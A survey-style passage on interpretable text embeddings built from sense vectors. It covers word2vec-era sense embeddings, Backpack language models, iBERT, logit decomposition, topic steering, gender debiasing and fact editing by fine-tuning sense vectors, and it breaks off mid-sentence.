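# Encoders built from sense vectors: can their embeddings be inspected and edited?

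## What it means for an embedding to be interpretable by design

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a document. Search engines compare embeddings to find texts that match a query, and classifiers take them as input, but people can seldom say what each number stands for. A small family of models, which began with the Backpack language model in 2023, tries to make embeddings interpretable through the model's architecture. Every word in the vocabulary has a few fixed vectors, called sense vectors, and the model's output at each position is a weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that depend on the context. A user can list the sense vectors that contributed to an output, and can change or remove one.

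iBERT is an encoder descended from the Backpack, a model that generates text. An encoder reads a whole text in both directions and returns embeddings. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025) set out to make meaning and style explicit in iBERT's embeddings "by design, not post-hoc".

### Words as vectors

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest embeddings are static: each vocabulary item has one vector, the same in every sentence. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018), in *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, credit word2vec, a method from 2013, with making them popular. One version of it, skip-gram, trains each word's vector to predict the words around it. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, write the probability that a word *c* turns up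 near a word *w* as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v(w)\cdot v(c)}}$$

where the dot product v(w)·v(c) multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Training raises this probability for pairs that occur together in real text and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

The same formula shows why a single coordinate rarely has a readable meaning. The formula uses only the dot products of the vectors, and rotating all the vectors together would change every coordinate but leave every dot product, and so every prediction, the same. The objective therefore doesn't favour any set of axes, and a coordinate that tracked "is a food" would do so by chance.

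In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) looked up the strongest coordinate of "insulin", "mint" and "oxygen" in a word2vec model. All three words had the same strongest coordinate, and the words that scored highest on it were "scalar", "tablespoon", "vesicular" and "dystrophy". *SPINE* (2017), which proposes more readable word vectors, says that people are "often clueless" about what a high value on a dimension signifies.

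The individual coordinates of newer whole-text embeddings look no easier to interpret. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that deleting a random half of the coordinates does only minor damage to retrieval and classification, which would be odd if each coordinate encoded its own property. The damage from removing coordinates varies by model, however. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found two models that barely lost classification accuracy when their embeddings were cut to 8 coordinates, 0.2% of their length, while a third, E5-large, lost about 13 points when cut to 128.

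### Several vectors per word, and sparser ones

Static embeddings have a second defect, which matters more for the history of sense vectors. They give a word with several meanings only one point in space. "Mouse" has to be near both rodents and computer equipment, so, as Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar explain, it pulls "rat" and "screen" towards each other.

The obvious remedy is to give the word more than one vector. In *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, Reisinger and Mooney (2010) described each occurrence of a word by the words in a ten-word window around it, clustered the occurrences, and kept one average vector per cluster. In a sentence about a book delivered to a man in prison, the closest word to "cell" is "protein" with the usual single vector and "incarcerated" with theirs. On a standard set of 353 word pairs, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose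 from 0.53 for one vector per word to 0.77 when they pooled clusterings with different numbers of clusters. They rightly avoided equating the clusters with dictionary senses, since one of the clusters for "position" was about hurricanes.

Neelakantan and colleagues learned the clusters and the vectors together. For each token, their procedure averages the vectors of the neighbouring words, picks the sense whose cluster centre is closest to that average, and updates only that sense. Each token therefore gets a single sense rather than a blend. With three senses allowed, "apple" got one vector near "pear" and "pumpkin", one near "microsoft" and "sony", and one near "macintosh" and "ibm".

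Blends turn out to be there anyway. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the ordinary vector of an ambiguous word is already close to a sum of the vectors its senses would have had:

$$v(\text{tie}) \approx a\, v(\text{garment}) + b\, v(\text{draw}) + c\, v(\text{fasten})$$

where the vectors on the right stand for "tie" as a piece of clothing, as a drawn match and as a physical act. No weight is negative, and in their theory each equals that sense's share of the word's occurrences in the training text. This looks a good deal like the sense-vector models of 2023 and after, with one large difference: the weights are frozen. A sentence about a football match cannot shift the mixture towards the drawn game.

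Arora and colleagues also warn that the same word vector equals infinitely many different sums of this kind, so a correct sum is no evidence that its parts are the word's senses. To identify the senses, they add the constraint that all words share about 2,000 building blocks and each word uses only a few.

A parallel line of work represents each word with only a few active coordinates, using sparse vectors in which most coordinates are zero. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, recoded finished word vectors of 300 numbers as vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zero. The recoding minimises the error in rebuilding the original plus a penalty on the size of the new coordinates. To test readability, they showed judges four words that score high on one coordinate and one outsider, and asked them to pick the outsider. In the set "naval,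 industrial, technological, marine, identity", for example, the outsider is "identity". Judges found the outsider 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, and performance on benchmark tasks rose by 4.2 points on average.

Many of these methods also forbid negative values. *SPINE* justifies this rule by arguing that people don't describe things by listing what they lack. For example, someone describing a city wouldn't mention that it doesn't have the Statue of Liberty.

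Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, named each coordinate after a word, so that "carbon" begins as 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.3 × fossil + 0.13 × wood, leaving out the grammatical terms. This is easy to read, but converting the original vectors loses information. On analogy puzzles (man is to king as woman is to what?), accuracy fell from 88% to 20% for the version with about 20 non-zero entries per word. The same vectors did slightly better than the originals at classifying film reviews, so how much recoding hurts performance depends heavily on the task.

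### What contextual encoders gained and lost

From 2018 on, most of this gave way to contextual embeddings, which a model computes for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 were early examples. BERT is an encoder in the sense above, while GPT-2 generates text from left to right.

BERT and GPT-2 bring in the context through attention. For each token *i* the model computes a vector called a query, and for each token *j* it may look at, a key and a value. The dot product of query *i* with key *j* gives a score *s*, usually after some rescaling. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights:

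$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so this step produces a weighted average of the value vectors. BERT in its basic form does this in twelve successive layers, with non-linear operations in between, and every layer after the first averages vectors that are already mixtures. To get one embedding for a whole text, an encoder typically averages the token vectors of the last layer. The similarity of two texts is then usually the dot product of their embeddings, often divided by the vectors' lengths to give the cosine similarity (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*).

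Ethayarajh (2019) measured this flexibility in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* by comparing the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 produce for the same word in different sentences. In every layer of every model, one fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation on average, after a correction for the fact that all vectors in these models point in roughly similar directions. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the models do not represent each word using a finite list of senses.

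This seems to be a problem for any design with a fixed number of vectors per word, though sense-vector models avoid part of it by mixing their vectors. The output for one token can draw on the sense vectors of every token in the context, in continuously varying proportions, so a finite set of vectors can produce infinitely many outputs.

Static embeddings are stored in a table, so anyone can look up "dog" and study its vector, though this may be clumsy. A contextual model has no such entry. It produces a vector for "dog" only within a sentence, after a dozen layers have mixed in information from the other words. Opitz and colleagues point out that this undermines even methods that compare two texts token by token, because earlier layers may have moved information from anywhere in the sentence, so a match between two final token vectors need not be a match between the words at those positions.

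### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

Most attempts to recover some readability are post-hoc, meaning that they apply a second tool to a trained model without changing the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on embeddings to test whether they carry a property such as a word's part of speech. Attribution methods divide a prediction or a similarity score among the input words. Sparse autoencoders rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, an approach similar to the one Faruqui and colleagues used for words. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that a probe can find a property the model never uses, and that an autoencoder reproduces the model's vectors only approximately. They think direct interventions on a model's internals do better, but yield many small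 findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

The alternative is to build a model whose structure supplies the explanation. Gao and colleagues count a method as interpretable by design if its readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. They place the Backpack in this group. Question-based embeddings also give the coordinates a meaning in advance. In one version that Opitz and colleagues describe, each coordinate holds the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it is about sports. Such embeddings do not yet seem to match dense ones in quality. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), a paper on this approach, cites iBERT.

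The best-known argument for building models that are interpretable by design is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the model itself, making the black box unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could imitate its predictions quite well with a rule about race, and a judge would then be given a reason that the first model never used. The argument is persuasive for courts and hospitals, where the inputs are often tables of meaningful variables, but it is less clear how far it applies to text, which does not come with such variables.

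Gao and colleagues' definition also doesn't exclude ordinary dense embeddings, since the model uses every coordinate of those in its computation too, and changing one changes the output. The two kinds of model differ in whether their components are readable, which can't be determined from a diagram of the architecture.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful, as they show with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions because they could trust the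 answer when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, and that models described as "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their cautionary example is attention. Attention weights are part of the model's computation, and researchers took them for built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on that reading. The example is relevant to iBERT, which also computes its mixing weights from queries and keys. However, iBERT's weights multiply fixed vectors in a final sum, whereas BERT's multiply vectors that earlier layers have already blended.

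A common test of faithfulness is erasure, which involves removing the parts that an explanation ranks highest to see whether the decision changes, then removing the lowest-ranked parts to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test assumes the parts contribute independently, though they don't endorse that assumption. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be faithful without exception, and call for grading faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough to use for one task or one region of inputs, but not for others.

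Whether an embedding built from sense vectors is interpretable by design depends on what a person can read from it, what they can edit, and what evidence shows that the reading is faithful. The share of each sense vector in an output can be calculated, but a name for that vector, such as "formality" or "emoji use", is someone's interpretation. Changing a sense vector will always change the output, so the test of an edit is whether it changes the intended behaviour and leaves the rest alone. A list of related words under each sense vector makes a label plausible. Better evidence would come from removing that sense vector, removing a different one for comparison, and finding that only the first removal eliminates the behaviour the label describes.

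## The Backpack language model: predictions as sums of sense vectors

A group at Stanford developed the sense-vector design in response to a practical problem. When a language model continues "The CEO believes that" with "he" far more often than "she", the bias presumably comes from the word "CEO", since replacing it with "nurse" reverses the bias. Ideally, one could correct this by changing "CEO" once and have the change hold in every sentence. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) point out that a Transformer, the layered attention network behind BERT and GPT-2, offers no good place to make such a change. A word's contribution in a Transformer depends on everything around it, so an edit that works in one sentence may have a different effect in the next.

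In the Backpack language model, a word's sense vectors never change with context, and a Transformer computes how much of each to use.

### From words to a prediction

A Backpack language model reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. It starts from an ordinary embedding of each word, *d* numbers long. A small feed-forward network processes each word independently of its neighbours and expands the word's embedding into *k* sense vectors of *d* numbers each. For a word *x*, these are C(x)₀ to C(x)ₖ₋₁, where the subscript is the sense index ℓ.

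Hewitt and colleagues generate the sense vectors with a network that has about 46 million parameters. Storing the vectors in a table would take about 618 million parameters (50,257 tokens × 16 senses × 768 numbers per vector), several times as many as the rest of the model. Using one network for all words may also explain why a given sense index tends to play a similar role for very different words, even though nobody trained the model to do this.

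Meanwhile a GPT-2-style Transformer reads the whole text so far. From its output the model computes a separate set of queries and keys for each sense index, and a softmax turns their dot products into weights, as in ordinary attention. These are the mixing weights α, which say how much sense ℓ of token *j* enters the output at position *i*. The output itself is a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\, \sum_{\ell=0}^{k-1} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

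To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of this output with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a logit, a raw score that a final softmax turns into a probability.

The Transformer's vectors are not included in the sum, so what it computes from the sentence affects the prediction only through the mixing weights. This distinguishes a Backpack from an ordinary Transformer, whose last layer can output nearly any vector.

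Two older models are special cases of the Backpack. The first is continuous bag-of-words, word2vec's alternative to skip-gram, which predicts a missing word from the plain average of its neighbours' vectors. It is equivalent to a Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights. The second is a single layer of attention applied directly to word embeddings. The name "Backpack" comes from a comparison with bag-of-words models, which add up word vectors without regard to order. A backpack is a more orderly kind of bag, and the model's weights depend on the order of the words.

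### A two-token example

Suppose the text so far is "river bank", each word has two senses, and vectors have two coordinates. The numbers are invented. Sense 0 is (1, 0) for "bank" and (0.2, 0.8) for "river", and the model gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Sense 1 is (0, 1) for "bank" and (0, 0.6) for "river", with weights 0.4 and 0.6. Then

$$\text{sense 0:}\quad 0.7\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0.2,0.8) = (0.76,\ 0.24)$$

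$$\text{sense 1:}\quad 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.6\,(0,0.6) = (0,\ 0.76)$$

and the output is the sum, (0.76, 1.00).

The weights for sense 0 add up to one, as do the weights for sense 1, so all four add up to two. In general, each sense index has its own softmax over the positions in the text, so each contributes one convex mixture of sense vectors. The output is the sum of these *k* mixtures, and the released model code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, does not divide it by *k*. A Backpack's output is therefore *k* times a convex mixture of sense vectors, where *k* is 16 in the main model.

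The model therefore cannot switch off a sense index. It can reduce the weight on sense 0 of "bank" only by moving that weight to sense 0 of another token. At the first token of a text there is no other token, so every weight is 1 and the output is the sum of that word's sense vectors.

It also limits which outputs the model can produce. In the example, sense 0 can only yield points on the line between (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0), and sense 1 only points between (0, 0.6) and (0, 1). The output therefore stays inside the parallelogram with corners (0.2, 1.4), (0.2, 1.8), (1, 0.6) and (1, 1), whatever the Transformer computes. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that the output is always the sum of one convex mixture per sense index, each taken over the vectors available for that index.

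Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers. They argue that a sufficiently complex weighting network could use the sense vectors as a set of axes if at least *d* of them are independent, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 16 senses per token, 48 different tokens could in principle supply enough. But reaching an arbitrary point from a set of axes usually takes some negative weights, which softmax never gives, and this weakens the argument. They say people also often worry about negation, and they answer that the weighting network can detect a "not" and redistribute the weights, provided that the words in the text supply the sense vectors needed.

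### Splitting a logit

Because a logit is a dot product with a sum, it is also a sum of dot products. The logit of a word *w* with output embedding *e* is

$$e_w \cdot o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell ij}\; \big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

with one term for each sense of each token. Continuing the example, let the output embedding of "water" be (0, 1) and that of "loan" be (1, −1):

| Part | Mixing weight | Contribution to "water" | Contribution to "loan" |
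|---|---|---|---|
| bank, sense 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| river, sense 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| bank, sense 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| river, sense 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.00 | −0.24 |

Several contributions are negative even though no weight is, because a sense vector can point away from a word. The difference between the two logits is 1.24, which makes "water" about 3.5 times as likely as "loan". Deleting sense 1 of "bank" without changing the other weights would reduce the difference to 0.44 and the ratio to about 1.6.

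The split is exact for logits and for the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities, but not for a single probability, because the softmax divides by a total over the whole vocabulary. Skianis and colleagues checked the arithmetic on the model that Hewitt and colleagues released. The contributions added up to the model's logits to within a relative error of 4 × 10⁻⁷, about what rounding would produce.

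In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, Chen and Kim, two Stanford students mentored by Hewitt, used the split to study why the model preferred one word over another. They subtract each part's contribution to the rejected word from its contribution to the chosen one. After "The nurse came into the room. When", parts from "nurse" contribute strongly to the preference for "she" over "he", as one would hope. Without the subtraction, the last token tends to stand out because it raises the scores of many candidate words together.

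Their result for grammar is stranger. A reader of "the authors laugh and" expects "smile" rather than "smiles" because of "authors". In the Backpack, "the" contributes most to that choice, mainly through its sense 5, which makes plural verb forms less likely. The model gives this sense more weight when the subject is singular. Chen and Kim confirmed the role of sense 5 by scaling it. Increasing it made the model choose singular verbs more often, and decreasing it made the model choose plural ones more often.

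They also took the mixing weights from plural sentences and put them into the matching singular sentences. With this two-verb structure, the model switched to the plural verb in 20 of 20 cases, and the reverse swap worked in 13 of 20. In simpler sentences like "the author laughs", the two swaps worked in only 7 and 1 of 20 cases. So for some constructions the weights carry the information about number. The split takes the weights as given, so it assigns that information to an article that is the same in both sentences.

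### Reading a sense vector

The weight on a sense changes with the context, but the term it multiplies, the dot product of a word's output embedding with the sense vector, does not. It can therefore be worked out once for every word in the vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the sense lens, the list of words that a sense vector most strongly predicts. (The name is from Skianis and colleagues; the procedure is from 2023.)

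For "science", the lens for sense 3 shows "fiction", "literacy" and "denial", which often come right after "science". Sense 7 has "replication" and "citation", sense 8 has "experiments" and "rats", and sense 10 has variants of "settled". None of these is a dictionary sense. Hewitt and colleagues think of them as different ways a word is useful for prediction. They kept the word "sense" because the vectors split a word's possible uses into components.

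Each sense index has a fairly consistent role across words. Sense 3 gives likely next pieces of text, such as "cutter" after "pizza" and "rate" after "interest". Sense 12 holds related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty" and "fast" for "quickly". Sense 14 of a verb holds typical objects of that verb, such as "bridges" and "rapport" for "build". Sense 7 seems to hold words associated with a proper noun, such as "macOS" and "Siri" for "Apple", or "Argentina" and "Barcelona" for "Messi". Hewitt and colleagues came up with the labels for these roles after looking at the word lists, and they chose which senses and words to print.

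A list of top words also shows only a small part of a sense vector, which has a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. The grammatical role of sense 5 of "the" shows up in its lowest scores, which go to words such as "were", "have" and "remain", so a user who looked only at the top words would miss it. Chen and Kim plotted the scores for whole vocabularies and found a bell curve for content words like "sports", but lopsided or multi-peaked curves for "and" and "the", with grammatical classes clustered in the peaks and tails.

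In the view of Hewitt and colleagues, the Backpack architecture guarantees how a sense acts on the output, but not that the sense will be readable. They write that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, "but we believe no architecture is". Whether the guarantee is useful, they argue, depends on how well the senses happen to specialise.

As a test that doesn't rely on reading lists, they compared sense vectors with human judgements of how similar pairs of words are. For each sense index they took the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors. They also tried the lowest similarity over all 16 indices, on the theory that near-synonyms should be alike in every respect. The scores are rank correlations with the human ratings:

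| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 124M parameters | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J, 6B parameters | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, lowest over all senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Best specialised method | 0.605 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.807 |

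Sense 12, which seems to capture relatedness, beats the word embeddings of GPT-J, a model some 35 times larger, on three of the four sets. Sense 14, which looked like a sense about verbs, is the best of the Backpack's measures on the verb set, SimVerb-3500. These results are decent evidence for both labels. The comparison with GPT-J is less impressive than the sizes suggest, because it uses only GPT-J's static table of word embeddings, and most of what GPT-J has learned about words is in the layers above. When Skianis and colleagues reran the test on the released Backpack, they got the same pattern, with values 0.02 to 0.07 higher.

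### Size, training and accuracy

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of 40, 100 and 170 million parameters on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Training covered about 52 billion tokens, roughly five passes over the data. For comparison, they trained Transformers of 30, 70 and 124 million parameters on the same text, each the same size as the Transformer inside the matching Backpack. The largest is the size of GPT-2 small.

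The largest Backpack and Transformer had similar perplexities, 20.1 and 20.2. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, the Backpack scored 37.5% and the Transformer 34.9%. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the Backpack scored 76.3% and the Transformer 81.9%. The Backpack scored lower on BLiMP at every size, and Hewitt and colleagues don't explain why.

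The Backpack matched the Transformer's perplexity, but it had 37% more parameters and took about 1.4 times as long to run. When Skianis and colleagues later trained both kinds of model at about 350 million parameters, the Transformer did clearly better, with a perplexity of 18.02 against the Backpack's 20.48.

With a shorter training run at the middle size, perplexity fell as the number of senses per word rose, from about 38.5 with one sense to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24 with 64. Extra parameters can't explain the first drop, since going from one sense to four added only 1.3 million to a model of 74 million. A model with one sense per word also has only one set of mixing weights per position, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having more vectors from that of weighting them independently.

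The paper left open whether the design would work in larger models. The same month, Stanford CRFM released *levanter-backpack-1b* (2023), which has 1.4 billion parameters and showed that it was at least possible to train a Backpack eight times as large as the paper's.

### Three ways to edit the model

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of intervention, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

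Steering text towards a topic was the most thoroughly tested intervention. Given a few words such as "arts" and "culture", the method scores all of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors in the vocabulary by how strongly they predict those words. During generation, it increases the mixing weights of the highest-scoring vectors. At medium strength, it multiplies the weights of the top 20% by 2.2 and those of the next 20% by 1.5. The multipliers then fade back to 1 as the topic appears in the text, because the model would repeat itself if they stayed high.

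The test used 500 generated samples for each of 17 topics, and a separate classifier checked whether they were on topic. Without steering, 7.4% of samples were on the requested topic. This rose to 12.1%, 24.3% and 35.3% at the three steering strengths. MAUVE scores how closely generated text resembles human text, with a maximum of 1. The Backpack's score fell from 0.92 without steering to 0.83 at full strength. Plug and Play Language Models, which steers a Transformer by adjusting its internal activations with gradients at each step, is much slower. It reached 37.7% on topic with a MAUVE score of 0.41. At around 24% on topic, the gap in MAUVE scores was narrower, with 0.90 for the Backpack and 0.81 for Plug and Play.

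Chen and Kim noticed that multiplying weights inflates all the logits, which makes the model overconfident in its top word, so they divided the output by the root mean square of the multipliers. With this change, 42.8% of samples were on topic at full strength. The requested words also appeared more often (4.8% against 3.5%), and Chen and Kim did not measure MAUVE, so the gain may have come with some loss of quality.

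The experiment closest to the opening problem concerns gender. Looking through sense lenses, Hewitt and colleagues saw that sense 10 of many profession nouns expressed a stereotype through pronouns. For "nurse" it raises "She" and lowers "himself" and "his"; for "developer" it strongly lowers "She" and "herself". They took 40 profession nouns, put them in short prompts like "My CEO said that", and computed

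$$\text{bias} = \text{average over prompts of } \max\left(\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})},\ \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}\right)$$

An unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack scored 4.34, and 2.88 with sense 10 of the profession noun set to zero. Tuning how much of that sense to remove for each noun, using a separate set of prompts, lowered the score to 2.16. The reported reductions of 44% and 65% are shares of the excess over 1.

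For the Transformer, they removed the direction between "he" and "she" from the noun's embedding, a standard debiasing method for static vectors, and the score went from 7.02 to 6.72. The contrast with the Backpack fits the argument for its design. An edited embedding in a Transformer must pass through a dozen non-linear layers before it affects the prediction. Removing sense 10 of "nurse" from a Backpack shifts the balance between "she" and "he" in the same direction in every context, and only the size of the shift depends on the mixing weight.

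A ratio of 2.88 is still far from 1, so the model also keeps this stereotype outside sense 10. Hewitt and colleagues did not compare the result with removing another sense of the same nouns, or measure what else the nouns lost. They show the most likely next words for one prompt about a nurse as sense 10 is gradually reduced, and these look reasonable. The sense's number is arbitrary, since Chen and Kim found the same behaviour in sense 44 of a model with 64 senses per word.

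The last intervention edits what the model associates with a name. To make "MacBook" an HP product, Hewitt and colleagues change each of its sense vectors *c* using the embeddings *a* of "Apple" and *h* of "HP":

$$c' = c + s\left(\frac{h}{\varphi} - a\right)$$

Here *s* is the dot product of *c* and *a*, divided by a squared vector length, and φ corrects for the different lengths of *a* and *h*. If *s* is the exact projection of *c* onto *a*, and *a* and *h* are perpendicular, the sense's score for "Apple" falls to zero and its score for "HP" rises by the same amount. A sense unrelated to Apple barely changes, because its *s* is near zero.

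After the edit, the model continued a sentence about the MacBook's form factor with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". A similar edit changed the American football player Tom Brady's team from the Patriots to the Colts. These few samples show that such an edit can work, but no success rate is given to show how often it does. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) built on this idea with a method that fine-tunes senses automatically.

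### Chinese, where tokens are not words

All of this depends on tokens that mean something. Hewitt and colleagues warned that word fragments are hard to interpret even in English, and might be harder in other languages. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) tests a model whose tokens are single Chinese characters. This is a hard case because most Chinese words have two or more characters. Some characters contribute a meaning to the word, while others, in words borrowed from foreign languages, contribute only a sound.

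The Chinese Backpack performed about as well as a Transformer at language modelling. With 134 million parameters it had a perplexity of 9.18, compared with 8.87 for a Transformer with 104 million, and at a smaller size the Backpack was slightly better. Its training was less stable than the Transformer's. The senses specialised again, partly in ways that suit Chinese. Sense 10 predicts characters that complete a word, such as those that turn 进 ("enter") into "settle in", "march" or "attack". Sense 12 predicts related characters, such as "early" and "night" for 天 ("sky" or "day").

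If no single token stands for a word, the model has to assemble the word's meaning from its characters. Sun and Hewitt guessed that it gives each character about the same share of the weight wherever the word appears. They measured these shares for 326 words in several prompts. The percentage of shares that stayed within 10% of their average was 85% for four-character idioms, 70% for ordinary compounds and 61% for loanwords. This order makes sense because an idiom's meaning has the least to do with its parts, so the model has to treat the idiom as a unit.

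The assembled word vectors agree less with human ratings than vectors trained on whole words do. On two sets of Chinese word pairs, the best sense index had correlations of 0.38 and 0.43 with the ratings. This was better than the Transformer's embeddings (0.23 and 0.33) but well below word2vec vectors trained on whole words (0.56 and 0.63).

Editing a character's sense vectors partly reduced the gender bias of words containing it. The word for "soldier", 士兵, combines "man" or "warrior" with "arms". Removing sense 15 from "arms" alone cut the word's bias score from 58 to 21. The same edit to one character cut the score for "police" from 24 to 9, but the score for "teacher" only from 4.7 to 3.7. Oddly, removing sense 15 from both characters of a word helped less than removing it from one. Removing sense 3, which had looked the most gendered on inspection, helped with "police" but not with other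 words. Sun and Hewitt suspect that the model spreads gender over several senses, perhaps because it was small and undertrained.

They could also shift the emphasis within a word. "Beach" is 沙滩, whose first character means "sand". When they multiplied that character's weight by four and held the word's total constant, the model became 1.4 times as likely to mention a castle and 0.6 times as likely to mention the sea. Multiplying the second character's weight instead reversed both effects. They could not do the same with loanwords, because a character that stands only for a sound has no meaning to emphasize. More recently, *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) moved from single languages to pairs, training a Backpack so that a sentence and its translation get similar mixtures of senses.

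Sun and Hewitt found a correct prediction that they could not trace to any individual sense vector, which is awkward for the whole approach. The idiom 画蛇添足, "drawing legs on a snake", means spoiling something by adding to it. Given the first three characters, the model correctly predicts the fourth. But no single sense index led the model to that character, and none of the 16 had an unusually high or low score for it. The prediction appeared only when they added all the sense vectors together.

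## Editing facts by fine-tuning a few sense vectors

In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues chose and edited sense vectors by hand. In 2024, Hewitt and five others at Stanford automated the edits and built a test for them in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. They give a model one plain statement, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and check whether it then predicts the capital in longer, more natural text. The edit should hardly change its other predictions. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (2024), Hewitt compares this aim to a good medicine's, which is to fix one problem without causing others.

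### The task

A canonical example consists of the start of a sentence, one or two continuations, and a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired behaviour. For a fact, the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer. For gender bias, it is the gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she". The model is trained on short statements and tested on different, mostly harder text. A statement about a capital has about 10 tokens, while the GPT-4-written test paragraphs average 110.

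| Dataset | Wanted behaviour | Success on a test passage | Statements | Test passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Know the capital | At least 20% probability on the capital | 119 | 583 |
| Company | Know the chief executive | At least 5% on the name | 86 | 403 |
| Temporal | Know about people and things that became prominent since 2019 | At least 5% on a related name | 76 | 486 |
| Stereoset | Avoid a stereotype ("researchers", "coldhearted") | Less than 0.1% on the stereotype | 1,053 | 1,053 |
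| Gender | Balance "he" and "she" after a profession | Probabilities within a factor of 1.5 | 20 | 360 |
| Hard syntax | Conjugate rare verbs | Right form 16 times as likely as the wrong one | 240 | 360 |

The thresholds for facts are low because even a model that has learned the fact gives some probability to other good continuations, such as "The capital of Mauritius is *near*...". An edit can therefore count as a success even if the model wouldn't write the right answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which an edit succeeds only if the generated text contains the new answer and not the old one.

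The edited model must also stay close to the original on a general sample of web text:

$$\frac{\text{average loss of the edited model}}{\text{average loss of the original model}} \le 1 + \varepsilon$$

The Stanford group tried three very tight limits, with ε at 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. For a model with the Backpack's perplexity of 20.1, the strictest allows a rise to about 20.1006.

However, an average can hide serious damage to rare words. If an edit affects one token in 100,000, the probability of that token could fall to a twentieth of its old value without breaking even the strictest limit. The group therefore also tested "hard negatives", texts in which an edit might wrongly apply. For capitals, these are passages where another city in the same country should come next, such as "Kyoto" in a passage about Japan's traditional temples. In an earlier workshop version, *Teaching language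 models with canonical examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues formally required good performance on hard negatives. The 2024 paper only reports it alongside the main results.

### Choosing and changing the vectors

Sense fine-tuning first selects the sense vectors to change. It scores each of the Backpack's roughly 800,000 sense vectors *c* on each example:

$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_t \alpha_{tc} \;-\; \lambda \cdot (\text{average total weight of } c \text{ in a general text})$$

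Here *t* runs over the tokens of the wanted continuation (and of the second continuation, if there is one), and α is the mixing weight that *c* receives when the model predicts token *t*. The constant λ is usually 1,000, so a sense that the model often uses in ordinary text gets a low score even if it matters for the example. The method keeps the top 5 to 12 senses for each example and pools them over the whole dataset.

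It then adjusts the chosen vectors by gradient descent to minimise

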